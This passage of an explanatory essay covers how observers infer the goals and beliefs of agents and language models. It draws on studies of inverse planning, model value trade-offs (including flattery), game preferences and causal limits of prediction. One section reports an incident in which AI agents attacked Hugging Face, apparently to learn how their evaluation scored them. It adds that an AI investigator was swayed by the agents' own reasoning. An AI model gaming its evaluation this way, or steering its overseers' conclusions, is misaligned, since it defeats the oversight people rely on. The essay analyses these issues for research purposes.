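3. For each hypothesis in turn, it estimates how likely the actor would be to take each available action if that hypothesis were true.
4. Once the actor has acted, ordinary code updates the probabilities by Bayes's rule.

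The last three steps repeat with every action. Nobody has to write a transition function, because the consequence model is implicit in the estimates of step 3, but the consequence model can still be wrong. In the stream example, a language model that associates white powder with poison would make the same mistake as the observer on the footpath, even with correct arithmetic in step 4.

### Restaurants and a birthday dinner

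Gelpí and colleagues adapted the food-truck experiment. An actor starts in a room from which only an open Chinese restaurant is visible, then walks through a second room to a third, where a Japanese restaurant first comes into view. The actor then turns back and eats Chinese food, although a Mexican restaurant is also open. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, the walk suggests that the actor likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. If the Japanese restaurant is open, the walk doesn't fit any strong preference.

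The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o and gave 20 hypotheses equal priors of 5%. LAIP raised the probability of the correct ranking to 48.4% when the Japanese restaurant was closed, and lowered the probability of the same ranking to 0.3% when it was open. When asked directly for the final probabilities without LAIP, GPT-4o gave 1.2% and 1.9%, so whether the restaurant was open barely affected its answer. Asking it to think step by step raised the figure for the closed restaurant only to 11.9%. Two more elaborate prompting methods raised the probability that the actor preferred Chinese food, which is what the actor ended up eating.

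A second study used ten walks and seven language models, and compared the answers with those of an optimal Bayesian model. The optimal model assumes that the actor gives any unseen restaurant a 95% chance of being open and makes a random move 1% of the time. Someone who likes Japanese food best therefore continues to the third room with probability 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. For someone who prefers a restaurant that is visibly open, the probability is at most 0.01. LAIP's answers correlated with the optimal model's at 0.94 when it used GPT-4o, and at 0.55 or higher when it used any of the other language models. With the plain and step-by-step prompts, no language model's answers correlated significantly with the optimal model's. Doing the arithmetic in code helped some of the weaker language models but made no difference to GPT-4o.

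These studies mostly test the inference, because the prompt described the rooms, what was visible from each, and how often restaurants close. General knowledge mattered more in a third study, in which Carol is planning a surprise birthday dinner and watches what her colleague Alice eats on four occasions. On three of them, Alice eats something other than her favourite foods because of what is available, where she is, or an illness. LAIP gave a combined probability of 37.1% to two hypotheses that matched Alice's real tastes, Thai and Indian food. A plain prompt gave those two 4.7% and gave 62.2% to hypotheses about plain or comfort food. LAIP used the knowledge that ill people often eat plain food whatever they usually like, which nobody had to program in. But this is one story about one character, whom another language model played.

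### Where language models misjudge what an actor knows

Gelpí and colleagues also tested LAIP on 300 scenarios in which someone searches an apartment and the observer has to infer what they are looking for.

| What the person believes | People | GPT-4 alone | LAIP with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | 85.8% | 48.0% | 78.4% |
| False belief | 76.7% | 42.7% | 46.6% |
| Belief updated during the search | 65.0% | 2.7% | 80.4% |

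LAIP did better than people when the person being observed had updated a belief, but it hardly improved on GPT-4 when the belief was false. An earlier method that combined inverse planning with a smaller, specially trained language model reached 68.0% on false beliefs, so the weakness doesn't seem to come from inverse planning itself. Perhaps GPT-4 predicted actions from where things really were rather than where the person believed they were. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old, and newer models may do better.

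The 2026 simulations in the last section are a reason for caution. Language models often lost track of an environment's state, and they tended to drop a misconception they were told to hold, which is a version of the curse of knowledge.

Language models can also adopt the actor's view too readily. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research nonprofit METR, concluded that OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated evaluation scored them, rather than to steal answers. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the records. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), their report called a manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time available, but also found AI models unreliable at this kind of investigation.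 In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI analysis "very credulous" and said that the agents' reasoning often swayed it.

An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence of what it expected, much like the boast that the river warden overheard. But if an observer accepts that reasoning without checking it, the agent can choose which beliefs the observer attributes to it. Agreement between the AI analysis and the agents' own account is therefore weak support for that account. This doesn't show that METR got the motive wrong, since people also worked on the investigation.

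### Inferring what a language model values

When a language model is the actor, its actions are often words, and the effect of a word is what the listener concludes from it. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines how models balance honesty and kindness. In one scenario, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star, and the model picks one of eight descriptions, such as "not amazing". From its choices, the researchers inferred how much weight the model put on informing the baker, on making the baker feel good, and on appearing to care about both.

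The answer depends on how the model interprets the words. Choosing "not amazing" is fairly honest if the model takes the phrase to describe a one-star cake, but it is flattery if the model takes it to describe a three-star cake. Murthy and colleagues therefore asked each model whether a speaker who gave a cake a certain number of stars would think each description fitted it. They used the answers in the inference instead of assuming that the models understood the words as people do.

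Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the models' inferred weights in the expected direction, and by more than similar instructions shifted people's. Models that reasoned before answering put more weight on being informative. The inferred weights predicted choices not used in the fitting better than random weights did, with an average squared error of 0.03 compared with 0.06. The method still assumes that a model chooses its words using the same meanings it gives when asked about them.

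*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) studies games of up to five rounds instead of single remarks. A language model plays with a scripted partner, and each player gets 10 tokens per round.

| Game | What the players decide | The conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | How many tokens to contribute | A contribution raises total earnings but costs the contributor money |
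| Collective risk | How many tokens to contribute | If the total is too low, both may lose part of what they kept |
| Common pool | How much effort to put into using a shared resource | Too much effort lowers the returns and can destroy the resource |

Choices also affect an environmental score, which the players see but which earns them nothing. The *Preference-Behavior Model* assumes that the language model values outcomes as follows:

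U = (1/10) · {θₘ[(1 − θₐ)X + θₐY] − θ_eq|X − Y| + θ_env·E}

X is the player's earnings, Y is the partner's earnings, and E is the environmental score. θₘ is the weight on money, and θₐ is the share of that weight that goes to the partner's money. θ_eq is the weight on avoiding inequality, and is negative for a player who likes inequality. θ_env is the weight on the environment. θₘ, θ_env and the absolute value of θ_eq add up to one.

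A low contribution might come from selfishness or from failing to think ahead. The model therefore estimates five features of the decision process along with the preferences: decisiveness, discounting of later rounds, how often the player considers only the current round (ω), a tendency to repeat the last choice, and how often the player chooses at random (ε). The probability of an action is then:

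P(a) = (1 − ε) · [(1 − ω) · P_full(a) + ω · P_one(a)] + ε/11

P_full comes from planning over all remaining rounds, and P_one from considering only the current round. There are 11 possible actions, from 0 to 10.

### Preferences in questionnaires and in games

Abels and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played 500 scenarios of every game and completed 15 standard and newly designed choice tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or paying to help the environment.

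Without instructions about what to value, all three models gave about equal weight to their own money and the other person's in the choice tasks. But in every game, the partner's estimated share of that weight was close to zero. The weight on the environment was also much lower in the games than in the choice tasks.

Poor planning over several rounds can't fully explain the gap. Abels and colleagues used the preferences from the choice tasks to predict the last round of each game, where there is nothing left to plan for. The language models still earned more for themselves than predicted. So a model's answers in the choice tasks don't reliably predict how it will weigh its own earnings against other things in a game. But the researchers described each game in only one way, and a different description might have changed the models' choices.

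In another set of tests, they told the models what to value, using 24 descriptions. The estimated preferences followed the instructions fairly well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the choice tasks. But for models that were told to care only about the environment, where the correct weight is 1, the estimates varied:

| Source of the estimate | Average environmental weight |
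|---|---|
| Collective risk | 0.985 |
| Choice tasks | 0.945 |
| Public goods | 0.879 |
| Common pool | 0.423 |

The estimate in the common-pool game may be so low because holding back can protect both the resource and the player's own earnings, so it can serve either motive.

Estimating preferences and decision habits together predicted new choices better than assuming that the models followed their instructions, even when that assumption left decision habits free to vary. Estimates from one game usually predicted a language model's choices in the others at least as accurately as an ideal planner that knew the instructions did. Estimates from the collective-risk game predicted choices in the other two best. This is good evidence that the estimates capture something stable across these games, though it doesn't prove that they separate preferences from decision habits correctly.

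### When the observer is wrong about the partner

In these games, an action's consequences depend partly on how the partner responds. Abels and colleagues told the language models the partner's rule and used the same rule when inferring the models' preferences. They acknowledge that otherwise a player's mistaken expectations about the partner could look like preferences.

For example, suppose the public goods game lasts two rounds, and every token contributed returns 0.6 tokens to each player. The player cares only about their own money, has a decisiveness of 3, and can contribute all 10 tokens or none. If the player expects the partner to copy the first contribution in the second round, contributing costs 4 tokens now and brings back 6 later. The gain of 2 tokens is worth 0.2 in the units of the formula, so the log-odds of contributing are 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and the player contributes 65% of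 the time.

An observer who assumes that the player expects no response sees only a cost of 4 tokens to the player and a benefit of 6 to the partner. To explain the same 65%, the observer needs:

3 × [−0.4(1 − θₐ) + 0.6θₐ] = 0.6, so θₐ = 0.6

The observer concludes that this selfish player puts more weight on the partner's money than on their own. The second round would reveal the mistake, because a selfish player then contributes only 23% of the time, while a player with θₐ = 0.6 would still contribute 65%.

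The opposite mistake is harder to detect. Suppose the selfish player expects no response and so contributes 23% of the time in both rounds, while the observer assumes that the player expects to be copied. The observer can explain every choice by setting ω to 1, meaning the player never thinks beyond the current round. The observer has then mistaken a belief about the partner for poor planning. A helper might try to teach the player to plan, when the player only needed to be told how the partner would respond.

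### When true beliefs leave later choices open

An observer may be unable to predict how an AI system will act in a new environment, even if the system is right about everything that happens in its training environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, call an AI *grounded* if it knows how likely each outcome is after each of its decisions in the training environment. They assume that the observer has the same information and knows what the AI wants. Even then, the AI may hold any of several causal models that fit the training data, and these can lead to different actions in a new environment.

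In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Patients come in five equally common types, which neither the AI nor the observer can tell apart in advance. Blood pressure is at either level 0 or level 1.

| Type | Blood pressure | After treatment 0 | After treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | Ill | Well |
| 2 | Level 0 | Ill | Well |
| 3 | Level 0 | Well | Ill |
| 4 | Level 1 | Well | Well |
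| 5 | Level 0 | Ill | Ill |

Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so an AI that wants patients to be well gives treatment 1. Now suppose all the patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that agree exactly about the training data but disagree about these patients:

| | Treatment 0 works | Treatment 1 works | Better choice |
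|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| Second model | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

The second drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already at level 1. Treatment 1 works for both types and treatment 0 only for type 4. The training data don't show how the other 60% would respond at level 1, so treatment 1 could work for 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 for 20% to 80%. The advantage of treatment 1 therefore lies between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1.0 − 0.2 = +0.8. Bellot and colleagues prove that these limits are exact, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

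If the second drug changed the blood pressure of only 10% of patients, and treatment 1 had the same known advantage of 0.2 among the rest, the observer could predict the AI's choice with certainty. Even if treatment 0 worked for all of that 10% and treatment 1 for none of them, treatment 1 would still have an overall advantage of 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.08.

The same uncertainty can mislead an observer about what the AI values. Suppose the AI holds the second model and starts to favour treatment 0. It believes that treatment 1 changes the chance of recovery by 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. An observer who assumes the AI holds the first model thinks it believes the change is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6. Using the ratio formula, the observer infers that the AI values recovery at −0.4/0.6 = −0.67 instead of +1, and so concludes that it wants patients to stay ill, an error the observer could not have detected from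 the training data.

Weaker assumptions leave even more room:

| What the observer knows | Range for the advantage of treatment 1 |
|---|---|
| The AI is grounded and wants patients to be well | −0.4 to +0.8 |
| The AI's beliefs may differ from the training data by up to 0.1 | −0.55 to +0.88 |
| The AI has its own idea of "well", which applies to at least 90% of patients who are well | −0.64 to +0.82 |
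| Something about blood pressure will change, but not what | −1 to +1 |

Evidence from further environments can narrow the range, just as an agent's pursuit of many known goals can reveal its world model.

Bellot and colleagues also ask how much harm an AI expects to do. They count a treatment as harmful to a patient who would have done better on the other one. Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. Given only these totals, the AI could believe that treatment 1 harms nobody, if everyone who would recover on treatment 0 would also recover on treatment 1, or that it harms 40% of patients, if the two treatments work for entirely different people. In the table of five types, the figure is 20%, because only type 3 does worse on treatment 1. Two AI systems could therefore give the same treatment equally often while expecting to harm very different numbers of people.

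We can infer even less from an AI's behaviour about whether it considers its decisions fair, meaning that a person would have done equally well as a member of another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that the data are always compatible with the AI believing its decisions are fair in this sense, and also with it believing something very different.

These results cover every causal model that fits the data, however implausible. A doctor who knew how blood pressure affects the disease could rule out many of these models, and Bellot and colleagues show that some knowledge of the causal structure narrows the range. The results also leave out anything the AI might say about its plans, because its statements may not match what it does.

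These limits matter for investigations of real incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether an agent would have been willing to behave even worse under different circumstances. An incident's record covers only the circumstances that arose, and several combinations of beliefs and motives may fit it. Investigators could narrow these down by testing the same agent in new situations, if they also check what it expects its actions to do in those situations.
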